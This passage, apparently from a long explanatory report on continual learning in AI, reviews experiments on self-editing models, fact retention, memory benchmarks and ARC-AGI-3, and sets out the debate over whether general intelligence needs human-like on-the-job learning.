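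In a model with 7 billion weights, self-edits raised accuracy on questions about a passage to 47.0%, from 33.5% with fine-tuning on the passage alone. But when the researchers applied several self-edits in a row, accuracy on questions about the earlier passages gradually fell. The reward had measured only how well the model learned the new passage.

Wang and colleagues changed the reward. Their model, also of 7 billion weights, reads a passage and names up to ten of its own layers to update. During training, the software tries ten such choices for each passage, scores them all and keeps the best. The score is

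accuracy on the new passage − λ × average drop in accuracy on earlier passages

If a choice gives 70% on the new passage but lowers results on the old ones by an average of 10 points, it scores 0.60 with λ = 1. A choice that gives 65% and lowers the old results by 2 points scores 0.63, so the software selects it. Each accepted update changes the model that makes the next choice, and a training stream contains 50 passages. Wang and colleagues report better learning and retention than with ordinary sequential fine-tuning.

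The model tended to pick layers containing important weights, the kind that elastic weight consolidation protects. The two approaches may be compatible, since the model chose only a few layers, but the result counts against a rule that important weights should never move. The scoring requires old passages and questions during training, but after training the model updates itself without them.

Self-distillation works much like the distillation DeepSeek uses to merge its expert models, but the teacher is a copy of the same model with the new fact or a demonstration in its prompt. The student writes the answers without seeing that material. Researchers call this on-policy because the training text comes from the model that is learning. Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts is also on-policy.

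Idan Shenfeld and colleagues at MIT argued in 2025 that on-policy training, in which a model practises on its own answers, causes less forgetting because it changes the model less. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all possible answers, where p is the old probability of an answer and q is the new one. Suppose a model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each. An update to 0.9 and 0.1 has a divergence of 0.51, while an update to 0.6 and 0.4 has one of 0.02. Both updates make the first answer more likely than the second, but the smaller one should do less harm to the model's other abilities. On-policy training tends to find these smaller changes. In 2026 Shenfeld and others reported that a model could learn several skills in sequence by self-distillation without getting worse at the earlier ones, though they tested it on models much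 smaller than the leading ones.

### Consolidation during "sleep"

The sleep method that Google publicised in October 2026 comes from a June 2026 paper whose first version appeared in 2025. It builds on HOPE's fast and slow layers, and its offline period has two stages. In one, memory consolidation, the software switches on unused weights in a slower layer. The enlarged model (the student) then learns to reproduce the knowledge of the model as it was before the expansion (the teacher). In part of this training, the student sees only the beginning of a text the teacher wrote and is rewarded for continuing it in a similar way. The software then switches off some of the fast layer's weights to make room for new material.

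In the second stage, "dreaming", the model writes its own practice material, emphasising what it learned recently, and trains on it with reinforcement learning. In models that contain many specialised sub-networks, called experts, the method also brings in randomly chosen experts to encourage connections between unrelated subjects.

Behrouz and colleagues report that sleep helped with learning facts, learning from a few examples, handling long texts and continual learning. The comparison with the brain is reasonable for the schedule and the replay, but each sleep also uses weights that were idle before, whereas people don't grow a new block of neocortex every night. A system in service for years would presumably need either a large reserve of unused weights or a way to clear out old knowledge.

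### Twenty facts in a row

*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, July 2026) tested a very basic form of continual learning. The researchers taught Alibaba's Qwen3 models invented facts one at a time, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a new adapter and merged it permanently into the weights, without replay. The main sequence used a model with 4 billion weights.

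They compared two kinds of lesson. One repeated the same statement in two formats, while the other used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and answers, and consequences of the fact. After either kind of lesson on a single fact, the model could recite it. But models taught by repetition often couldn't use the fact, for example to work out that a Zorvathine container would not stay solid if it held liquid nitrogen. The share of their answers that at least stated the fact was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. Varied examples cut that gap to 3 or 4 points, and a model with 8 billion weights showed the same pattern.

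After being taught twenty facts, the model trained by repetition correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen, while the model trained on varied examples correctly answered 46%. With a second set of facts, the scores were 2.9% and 36.8%. The researchers call this an independent replication, but the same team ran it, so it shows only that the result doesn't depend on one list of facts.

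Surprisingly, the way the model learned a fact made little difference to whether it survived. In a separate test, the researchers taught one fact and then ten others:

| Original fact | Ten later facts | Questions about the original fact answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | Repeated statements | 9.0% |
| Varied examples | Repeated statements | 7.8% |
| Repeated statement | Varied examples | 47.8% |
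| Varied examples | Varied examples | 44.2% |

A good first lesson therefore offers little protection if later lessons are crude. An assistant that learns from users would face this problem regularly, because people often repeat a correction in the same words.

Forgotten facts also left traces. In 54 cases, the model taught by repetition failed every question about an earlier fact but still gave the original statement a higher probability than it had before learning the fact. Typically, 69% of the increase from learning remained. This doesn't establish that anyone could recover the forgotten facts. About two thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a later fact, so learning new facts seems to have interfered with recalling earlier ones.

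The main comparison also included self-distillation. The model kept 13% when it trained on answers the teacher had written beforehand. When it trained on its own answers, it kept 27% or 31%, depending on how the training compared the probabilities. This supports the claim that on-policy training forgets less, but ordinary fine-tuning on varied examples kept 46%. The test may put self-distillation at a disadvantage, because each teacher was the model produced by the previous updates. Forcing successive adapters to use separate directions in the weights, another common proposal, made little difference.

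The damage to general ability is more worrying. The average score on 100 unrelated questions about maths, general knowledge and following a format fell from 81.0% to 62.3% after the model was taught twenty facts using varied examples. The drop is about three times the standard error expected for a test of this size, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Few customers would accept that loss for twenty facts, fewer than half of which the model could use reliably.

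There are three reasons not to generalise too far from this experiment. Most of the facts contradicted what the model had already learned, which made them harder to learn than a new supplier code. Repetition also moved the weights further than varied examples did, so the smaller updates from varied examples may explain part of the difference in retention. Finally, O'Neill and colleagues deliberately left out replay to test how well a model learns without it, and these methods did poorly. The overnight adapters in the previous section recalled about 80% of a project's details, but they trained on the whole history each time.

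### Reading a headline about a self-editing model

The Rio Times headlined its story on a November 2026 preprint "Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights". The headline is accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean that a model had begun to learn continually. They can check what happened in the preprint itself, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026).

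In one experiment, a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion weights could edit those weights in a Python workspace that blocked gradient descent. It had its graded answers to practice problems and could run itself up to 20 times per session to test its edits. The researchers' software then tested the chosen edit on 256 reserved problems, and the model decided whether to submit it. It submitted an edit in three of eight sessions and withdrew in the other five. The three edited versions scored 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8% on 490 held-out maths problems, compared with 57.2% for the original model. The first gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

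Fan and colleagues write that over these sessions the model in use only got better. But every session started from the original weights, and the sessions differed only in their random seed. The curve rises because each submitted edit replaced the previous one, and the three happened to come in ascending order of score. Three different scores in random order would do that one time in six. If the best session had come first, the curve would have fallen after it.

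The next thing to ask is what improved. An answer counted as wrong if the model was still thinking when it reached a limit of 16,384 tokens, and some answers had got stuck repeating a sentence. The best edit reduced the share of answers that ran out of tokens from 33.6% to 26.1%. Dividing each accuracy by the share of answers that finished gives

before: 57.2 / 66.4 = 86%
after: 63.8 / 73.9 = 86%

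The edited model finished more answers, but those it finished were no more likely to be right. The edit raised one setting by the same amount in 48 layers. This is a useful repair, and it's impressive that the model found it without gradient descent. But it is weak evidence that the model learned any mathematics, and it doesn't involve retaining a series of lessons. The held-out problems were all maths, so we can't tell from the score whether the edit harmed other abilities.

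A related experiment fits this reading. The Rio Times reports that GPT-6 Astra edited a small model that tended to repeat itself, raising its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Astra couldn't improve another small model that rarely repeated itself.

The preprint also describes a model that repaired a damaged copy of itself. The researchers had replaced eight rows of one grid of weights with strong noise, which cut the copy's score to zero. The model found the faulty grid, limited its extreme values and brought the score back to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for an undamaged model. The undamaged model did the reasoning, so the damaged copy did not repair itself. The claim that the ability emerges with scale rests on one family of models. The versions with 4 and 9 billion weights made edits that broke them, and the version with 2 billion made no edit, but each had only one session on its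 own weights.

The Rio Times had found no independent replication by 26 November, ten days after it says the preprint was released. A more informative headline would be "In the best of eight separate attempts, an AI model edited itself to finish more maths answers."

### What has been shown at the scale of leading models

| Method | Weights in the model | What it learned | Main result | Main limitation |
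|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual backpropagation | Small image and robot networks | Thousands of image pairs | Kept its plasticity | Not a test of forgetting |
| In-cell learning with replay | 8 billion | Six tasks in sequence | Earlier tasks kept at least 92.8% of their first score | New tasks learned about half as well by the end |
| HOPE | 0.76 to 1.3 billion | New languages, categories and documents | Beat standard transformers on several tests | No test of new skills in real-world settings |
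| SEAL | 7 billion | Facts from passages | Accuracy rose from 33.5% to 47.0% | Earlier passages faded |
| Twenty-fact study, varied examples | 4 billion | Twenty facts in sequence | 46% correct on earlier facts | General score fell by 18.7 points |
| Self-editing | 27 billion | One edit per session | Gain of 6.6 points | Gains did not accumulate |

Outside estimates put leading models at a trillion weights or more, over a hundred times the size of the models in most of these experiments. It isn't clear whether larger models forget less. They have more spare capacity, and in Liu and colleagues' six-task runs, the model with 8 billion weights retained more than the one with 1.7 billion. But Transformer reports some evidence that larger language models forget more.

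Leading models already learn through weight changes in post-training and through customers' adapters. These updates use prepared data, and developers can test the result before they release it. None of the public experiments described here updated a leading general model hundreds of times from everyday use and then showed that it kept both the early lessons and its general skills. The laboratories may have unpublished results. Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed, but outsiders haven't seen that evidence, so they can't assess it.

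Independent checks also vary in how directly they test these methods. Wang and colleagues used a model that SEAL had trained to prepare their lessons, which shows that another group could build on the method, but they didn't repeat the original experiment. The twenty-fact study comes closer to an outside test of on-policy distillation, and it confirmed its advantage over off-policy training in one small model. A company that says it has scaled up one of these methods should report its own measurements of retention and general ability, because the published results come from much smaller systems.

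## Tests of learning, as distinct from tests of existing skill

Most published scores for AI systems measure what a model could already do when the test began. A frozen model can score 95% on a law exam and 95% on a similar exam the next day, having learned nothing in between. To find out whether a system learns, a tester has to measure how much its results change with experience.

A higher score on later tasks doesn't by itself show that a system has learned. Suppose an assistant completes 40% of its first twenty office tasks and 60% of the next twenty. The later tasks may have been easier. To check, the tester should run the same assistant again with its memory off, so that it starts each task afresh. If it then completes 55% of the later tasks, experience added 5 percentage points to its score on them, and the rest of the rise came from the tasks being easier.

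Agents that improve by rewriting their own prompts and tools need the same scrutiny. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) point out in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* that most reported gains from such methods are one-shot. Developers tune an agent once on a fixed benchmark, then report the improvement as if it were a stable property of the method. A deployed agent keeps meeting new tasks, and a single round of tuning can't show whether it would keep improving.

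### Gain, forward transfer and backward transfer

The simplest measure of learning is gain:

gain = score with memory − score without memory

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, also divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (score with memory − score without memory) / (maximum score − score without memory)

An assistant that goes from 40 to 55 out of 100 gains 15 of the 60 points available, a normalised gain of 25%. One that goes from 88 to 91 gains only 3 points, but its normalised gain is also 25%. Normalised gain lets a tester compare strong systems with weak ones, though it magnifies noise near the top of the scale, where going from 98 to 99 counts as 50%.

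Forward transfer measures how learning earlier tasks affects a system's performance on a task it hasn't practised yet. For each task after the first, the tester takes the system's score just before it learns that task and subtracts its score from before it learned any of the tasks. The tester then averages these differences. Suppose the system initially scores 40 on task two and 50 on task three. After learning task one, it scores 46 on task two, and after also learning task two, it scores 48 on task three. Forward transfer is (6 − 2)/2, or +2 points.

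Backward transfer measures what later learning does to earlier skills. It is the mean, over the earlier tasks, of the final score minus the score just after learning that task. For K tasks:

backward transfer = [(final₁ − learned₁) + … + (finalₖ₋₁ − learnedₖ₋₁)] / (K − 1), where k = K

Suppose a system learns three tasks, and by the end its score has fallen from 80 to 50 on task one and from 85 to 70 on task two. Backward transfer is the average change, (−30 − 15)/2, or −22.5 points. The third task doesn't count because the system learned nothing after it. A positive result would mean that learning later tasks had improved the earlier skills.

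A company could advertise a backward transfer of zero, meaning no average change in scores on earlier tasks, for a system that had never learned anything. Even among systems that do learn, the one that forgets least may not be the best. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) tested two versions of a method that adapts the software around a model and leaves its weights alone. On a series of text tasks, the more protective version forgot less on average (0.27%, versus 0.40%) but had a lower final score (70.65%, versus 76.10%). An announcement that reports low forgetting should therefore also give the system's score on each task just after learning it.

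### Benchmarks built around a stream of tasks

Continual Learning Bench, from two American universities and the data company Snorkel AI, contains 301 problems in six sequences. Each sequence contains regularities that a system can discover only by working through it. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon product reviews. The column names are deliberately obscure, and the database stores prices in whole cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent may run 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes formats, so the agent has to discard some of what it learned.

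In other sequences, agents fix problems in a shared codebase, play poker against an opponent with exploitable habits, or map which radio channels are in use even though some transmitters fall silent for long periods. Two or three experts in each field checked that the tasks were realistic and that experience should help.

Asawa and colleagues tested several ways of carrying experience forward. The simplest leaves the whole history in the context window. Mem0 automatically saves memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, ACE maintains a playbook of lessons, and Claude Code relies on compaction. The table compares normalised gains in the paper with those on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page in late November 2026:

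| System | Gain in the paper | Gain on the leaderboard | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, whole history | 25.4% | 24.1% | $30 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 24.1% | $39 |
| GPT-5.4 with Mem0 | 20.2% | 22.4% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4, whole history | 20.1% | 18.9% | $18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole history | 19.5% | 19.5% | $50 |
| GPT-5.4 with ACE | 8.6% | 7.7% | $63 |
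| Gemini 3.1 Pro, whole history | 6.2% | 3.6% | $15 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems. That is fair for ACE, which cost the most and gained little, but too strong for Mem0. When both used GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained as much as keeping the whole history, and it ranks higher on the leaderboard. The paper's margins of error for those two are 5.9 and 9.1 points, so the order near the top isn't settled.

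The results for memory were slightly better in a separate test. *SCLATE* (2026) ran ten models through 346 rounds of work, and having some memory clearly helped, since every memory set-up beat the same harness without it. But some harnesses already keep their own notes, and adding another memory system lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons, so a more elaborate system may not help.

Models can rank differently on gain and final performance. Gemini 3.1 Pro learned from the sequences, but even with its whole history available it scored below GPT-5.4 with no memory. Someone checking a claim about learning needs to know the gain, although a buyer who wants good work today would choose on final performance.

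Agents often formed a wrong belief early and kept it despite feedback. In a sequence on patient survival, where each clinical study codes its data differently, even the top system stayed near zero with or without memory, although experts had judged the patterns learnable. GPT-5.4, given its whole history, improved while conditions stayed the same but kept almost no advantage on the first problem after they changed. An employee like that would get better at each client's work but start nearly from scratch with the next client.

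We can't yet tell from these results how far the systems are from human performance. Snorkel AI is still collecting human scores for some of the tasks, and people might find parts of the suite very hard. The results also don't include any method that updates weights. The leaderboard is out of date, since its newest model is Claude Opus 4.7, while the same page lists scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on other benchmarks.

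The choice of task sequence has a large effect on any measure of gain, because even an excellent memory helps little when the tasks are unrelated. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary sequences with ones built so that later tasks can reuse partial solutions, evidence or working methods from earlier tasks. The comparison covers coding, online research and language reasoning.

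The ordinary task sequences hardly distinguished one memory design from another, while the controlled ones showed more clearly which designs helped agents learn new things. On ordinary sequences and held-out tasks, memory often added little and sometimes made agents worse. A company could therefore get an impressive gain, or a rival could make the same product look useless, depending on how much the tasks they chose overlap, so both should publish the sequence they used.

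*EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) tests whether agents that act in an environment can reuse what they learn. The agents first learn basic tasks, then attempt advanced ones that combine three to six elementary actions. Their advantage over agents without the learning phase shrank at first, then settled at around 30 percentage points, even on combinations that the latter could barely solve. This is reasonably good evidence that agents can recombine what they have learned, at least over short sequences of actions.

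### Which method suits which kind of change

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), published in July, compares eight methods on one small model, Qwen3-8B. Two of them only change text that the model reads: GEPA rewrites the prompt, and ACE keeps its playbook. Two use supervised learning, either ordinary fine-tuning or self-distillation. Two use reinforcement learning, one of which (SDPO) also involves distillation. The last two, Cartridges and In-place TTT, compress context into a compact trained form or temporary weight changes. The main experiments covered four kinds of change, though only two methods took part in the last:

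| Kind of change | Strongest results | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated subjects in turn | Self-distillation finished at or above its starting score in all three | GEPA improved by almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of it |
| Facts that changed on Wikipedia | GEPA scored highest on changed facts, at 0.24 out of 1; the reinforcement learning method GRPO averaged 1.6 points above its baseline | GEPA's score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 |
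| Company reports over six years | Self-distillation reached about 62% on later years, from roughly 50% | GRPO got worse on both past and future years |
| Chains of actions in an email app | ACE raised success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%; fine-tuning raised a smaller model from 0% to 40.0% | Success was close to zero on ten-step chains |

The broad conclusion, that no method wins on every kind of change, is convincing. The individual victories are shakier.

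In the first experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, then about biology. Each subject required its own answer format, and a correct answer in the wrong format scored zero. GEPA's collapse on finance after the biology lessons may be partly a formatting problem that a user could fix in one line. Self-distillation's better result still matters, because format errors are a nuisance in practice, but the experiment doesn't establish that GEPA lost its knowledge of finance.

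The results of the Wikipedia experiment changed more when the researchers cleaned it up. The original version counted reformatting and other cosmetic edits as changed facts, and gave no credit for answers that were only slightly right. Self-distillation seemed to corrupt unchanged facts, with its score on them falling from about 0.30 to 0.15. When the researchers removed the cosmetic edits and allowed partial credit, the damage disappeared, along with any sign that self-distillation had learned the new facts. Reinforcement learning still comes out ahead, with GRPO and SDPO both reaching about 0.22 on the last set, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model, but the gap is small and comes from a single run.

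In the finance experiment, the model read annual reports from 2015 to 2020 and predicted whether each company's shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Each year had 50 test reports. By the end of the sequence, only one later year could have been left to test, so 62% accuracy means 31 correct predictions out of 50, where guessing would average 25. Guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time, so the result is too weak to trade on.

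The email experiment is closer to ordinary use, because each step depends on what the agent did before. For example, the agent might create a label, rename it, then apply the renamed label to a message. But the playbook and fine-tuning were tested on different models, and the fine-tuned model learned from a stronger agent's successful attempts. So the experiment shows that both approaches can help, but not which is better.

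The methods also didn't learn from the same data. In the first three experiments, ordinary fine-tuning, self-distillation and reinforcement learning saw 500 new examples per stage, or about 16 weight updates. The compression methods could draw on material from every stage so far, so some of their stability may come from reusing earlier material. Ordinary fine-tuning also used a step size a tenth as large as self-distillation's in two of the experiments, because larger steps made the model collapse.

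The paper concludes that prompt-based methods alone are not enough for most kinds of change. That seems right for an 8-billion-weight model with its reasoning mode switched off. But leading models follow long instructions much better and might benefit more from a playbook, so the result is weak evidence that they need weight updates.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 turn-based games with no instructions. A player must explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions an AI needs relative to a human. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the benchmark squares this ratio, so an AI that takes twice as many actions gets roughly a quarter of the credit. Only moves that change the game are counted, so a model can think for any length of time without lowering its score.

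ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, participants got the same information as the AI and had a single attempt at each game. ARC Prize dropped or revised games that proved too hard, and at least two people beat each game that remained. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is therefore true of people collectively, but a typical person might well get stuck on some.

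Every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark was released in March 2026. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that a model sometimes finished a level without understanding which of its actions had worked, or mistook the game for one it knew from training.

Astra did vastly better in September, though its score depends on the harness:

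| Harness | What the model keeps as it plays | Best score | Reasoning effort | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes it chooses to carry forward | 62.7% | Maximum | $26,098 |
| Provider Adapter | Its hidden reasoning, with compaction of long conversations | 99.9% | High | $18,817 |

The claim that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels comes from a run with the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort. That run scored 98.6%, so the action count doesn't come from the run behind either headline score. ARC Prize also found that Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. The human median covers only people who completed the level, which probably makes it harder to beat, so Astra's advantage on this measure looks solid.

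The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies because every model gets the same simple interface. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected the site's launch coverage, which had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The correction's headline is a little unfair to Astra, which scored eight times as high as Sol under the same conditions.

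The harness matters a great deal, though. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% in the Standard harness and 96.7% in the Provider Adapter. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a similar effect in Sol. The test software had been discarding the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI compacted them instead and let Sol keep its earlier reasoning, so it no longer had to work out the game from scratch on every turn. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the explanation. A model can learn much more within a session, with the same weights, if the software preserves its earlier reasoning.

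Astra's records of its games also look like learning in the everyday sense. It invented a compact notation for positions, rules and unfinished plans. In a separate set-up with coding tools, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, added rules for combat, then modelled the moving patrols and checked its predictions against what happened. The human players had no such tools, so it would be unfair to compare them with Astra in that set-up.

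It is less clear how much of its skill Astra learned from the games and how much it already had. ARC Prize compared two kinds of memory, but neither harness switched memory off completely. Astra's scores come from games that ARC Prize keeps semi-private, which makes them much better evidence than scores on the public games, which anyone building a harness can study in advance. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho that reached 100% on the public games in July, before Astra's release. A developer can also train a model on thousands of similar games. The action count doesn't include that practice, or the years that some of the human players had spent playing video games.

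The benchmark doesn't test retention over months. People attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, or around ten minutes per game, and the comparison doesn't include a later retest of them or Astra. ARC Prize could invite the same people back after six months and count how many fewer actions they need than newcomers. With its weights frozen and its old notes gone, Astra would start from scratch each time. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most jobs, as ARC Prize acknowledges.

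Newer models may have passed 62.7% since September. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accepts results from both harnesses, so it matters which one a new score comes from. Scores on the Standard harness still have plenty of room to improve, but we would learn almost nothing from a rise from 99.9% on the other.

### What a convincing test would need

No benchmark described here tests everything that an announcement of human-like learning implies. A convincing test would need all of these:

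- Unseen tasks. The tester should invent the rules and facts, or keep them private, so that the system can't already know them. Continual Learning Bench's obscure database is a good model.
- A control with memory off, using the same release and the same tasks. Where a product has no such switch, a fresh account for each task is a reasonable substitute.
- Long duration. Sequences in Continual Learning Bench have between 12 and 120 problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has agents play part of a game ten times in a row, with notes as their only way to keep specific information when the software compacts the conversation. Both are still a long way from six months in a job.
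- Retests of old skills, including those the system had before the test began. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) warns that a rule learned from one kind of programming error can end up in the instructions for another kind. A test that covers only the newest lesson would miss the damage.
- A fixed budget of experience. The tester should count examples, corrections and attempts, including simulated ones. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) gives agents a fixed budget for each of a series of machine-learning research tasks, then measures how earlier work changes where they start, what they try and how well they finish.
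- Human controls, with the same information and practice and the same retest dates.
- Outside administration. Someone with no stake in the result should choose the tasks and their order, run the system, name the harness and publish every run.

For example, a university could invent thirty procedures for a fictional company, such as how to approve refunds or name files. The system and twenty new recruits would learn ten procedures a month, with five corrected examples of each. The testers would set ten new cases per procedure right after the lessons, and again six months after the last one. Each round would have 300 cases, so a score of around 80% would have a standard error of 2.3 points if the cases are independent. If the recruits fell from 85% to 65% and the system from 85% to 75%, the system would have retained more than the recruits. The university would still need to check the system's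 general abilities and its score with its memory turned off.

A six-month wait tests people's memory more than software's, because saved notes and frozen weights don't fade. A system is more likely to lose its lessons when it has to learn many other things, or when its developer replaces the model. The testers should keep both the recruits and the system working between the lessons and the final exam, and report how much work each did. If the company releases a new model in the meantime, they should let the product update as it would for a customer and report scores from before and after the update.

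## Does general intelligence require human-like learning?

A frozen model could fail every test of retention and still do most of the work people do for a living, if it learned enough in training. Many of the people who expect AGI within a few years disagree with those who expect a longer wait about whether this can happen. Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI won't replace most office workers until it can learn on the job, while Dario Amodei thinks it may do so without learning as people do. They argued about this at length in Patel's February 2026 interview with Amodei, *We are near the end of the exponential*.

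### The argument from scarce experience

The case that human-like learning is necessary runs roughly as follows:

1. Much of the skill in a job is local, meaning it applies to one firm, client or laboratory, and tacit, meaning that the people who have it can't fully write it down.
2. A system meets this knowledge only in deployment, once it is doing the job.
3. For many jobs, nobody can build a simulation in which the system could practise thousands of times beforehand.
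4. So a system that can't learn from a small amount of real experience won't be able to do most jobs.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel illustrates local skill with a dinner conversation. A biologist said her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel responds that other labs prepare their slides differently, and that the biologist's lab would need a separate training run for each small task, whereas a human assistant just needs someone to explain it.

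The anecdote doesn't show how much of a typical job is like this. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by the AI testing organisation METR, provides one of the few relevant measurements. It compared how long different people took to resolve issues in METR's own software. Skilled contractors who were new to the code took between 5 and 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The comparison covered only a few issues, but it suggests that local knowledge saves a lot of time even in programming, where people write a great deal down.

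The claim that such knowledge appears only in deployment is weaker, because much of it is recorded. When Patel asked how an AI could match a video editor with six months' experience, Amodei answered that it would study the earlier interviews, the history of edits and the reactions online, then question Patel and his staff. Patel himself says an AI could read a company's whole message archive in minutes. The records would still omit some things, such as which jokes a host regrets. The AI could ask about those, but people are often bad at explaining what they know.

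Simulation is also getting easier in some fields. In the Sequoia Capital interview with Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed, the host objected that newer self-driving companies train mostly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers had to build each simulator, find where it differed from real roads and fix it, and he asked whether we want to solve only problems that someone can hire such a team for. Patel concedes in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that models may soon program well enough to build accurate copies of office software for themselves. It is harder to see how they would accurately simulate Texas politics in 1948, his example of a setting where an AI would have to out-advise Lyndon Johnson.

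Even if all this is right, it leaves open where the learning has to be stored. A model that picks up a biologist's standard from three examples in its context window has learned from scarce experience. Anyone who claims that the weights must change also has to show that a context window and notes can't hold what a person learns on the job. Patel tried to do this in his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast by imagining saxophone lessons in which each student makes one attempt, leaves at the first mistake, and is replaced by a student who has only read notes on the failures so far. Nobody would learn the saxophone that way, and the comparison works well for skills that are hard to describe, but an accountant's conventions are much easier to write down than a saxophonist's breathing. He later added that people compress what they learn, which helps them generalise, whereas a context window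 keeps everything word for word. This is plausible, although the experiments described earlier show that writing facts into weights can also leave a model unable to use them.

### How Patel's case has changed

In June 2025 Patel based his argument mainly on his own attempts to use the models. He thought people are useful more because they build up context, examine their failures and improve with practice than because of their raw intelligence. He estimated that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had told him that even if progress stopped, companies could collect enough data to automate white-collar tasks within five years.

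Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied under the essay that people and models differed in degree. He guessed that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which reinforcement learning could imitate. He said models did this worse because they assessed their own work less reliably and learned less from each attempt, but both were improving. He also doubted that learning was the main obstacle for most tasks. At the time, AI agents couldn't match a programmer given three hours, usually because they got confused or were bad at acting on their own.

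By December Patel was arguing that the laboratories wouldn't need to pay for training in one office skill after another, as they were doing, if a human-like learner were close. He also admitted that he had raised his standard for AGI. If he had seen Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. It couldn't, so he concluded that jobs require more than he had realised. His standard was now the complete automation of, say, 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

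In June 2026 Patel conceded much more in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, writing that the laboratories' revenue suggests training models on common tasks is enormously valuable, however inefficient. He said that whether a job needs human-level efficiency depends on how often it presents problems unlike anything in training, which he called a question about jobs more than about AI. In his second essay that month, he complained instead about wasted experience. He estimated that laboratories spend 30 to 50% of their computing on serving users, and said the model learns nothing from it, although real use reveals its mistakes and its customers' unwritten rules.

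The later argument is narrower, since it mostly concerns work that is rare, slow or impossible to repeat. It is also harder to answer by pointing to better products. An assistant that remembers one customer's taste would have answered much of the 2025 complaint, but the underlying model wouldn't learn anything from it about winning court cases.

### What other critics think is missing

People often cite Sutskever, Sutton, LeCun, Karpathy and Tworek together as sceptics of current language models, though they object to different things.

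Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, thinks the basic fault of current models is poor generalisation. "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people," he says in Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He likens them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, when most of us would expect a student who does very well after 100 hours to have the better career. In his view, even a superintelligence would start as a learner. Ojha reports in *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era* that Sutskever imagines a "superintelligent 15-year-old" with a huge capacity for growth but incomplete knowledge. Copies of it could learn thousands of skills across the economy and pool them.

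Sutton's reason for continual learning would apply even to a model that generalised well. His "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains many other agents. An agent's knowledge is therefore a crude approximation, which it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does. Endless synthetic data wouldn't help until an expert had worked out which data to generate. He also mentions people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and can't walk, then relearn over two or three years by watching their feet.

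The hypothesis explains well why learning has to continue, but not how fast it must happen or who must do it. A developer that releases a new model every few months is also adjusting an approximation, though only to what its staff noticed and thought worth including.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects mainly to what large language models predict. Transformer quotes him as saying, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." His preferred design, JEPA, predicts a compressed description of what comes next, rather than the next token, and ignores unimportant detail. He wants to use such a "world model" to try out actions before taking them, and to pair it with a system that acts and learns from the consequences. A robot running one version, V-JEPA 2, moved unfamiliar objects on command. Updating a language model's weights every night wouldn't address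 his objection if the model still lacked a good account of cause and effect.

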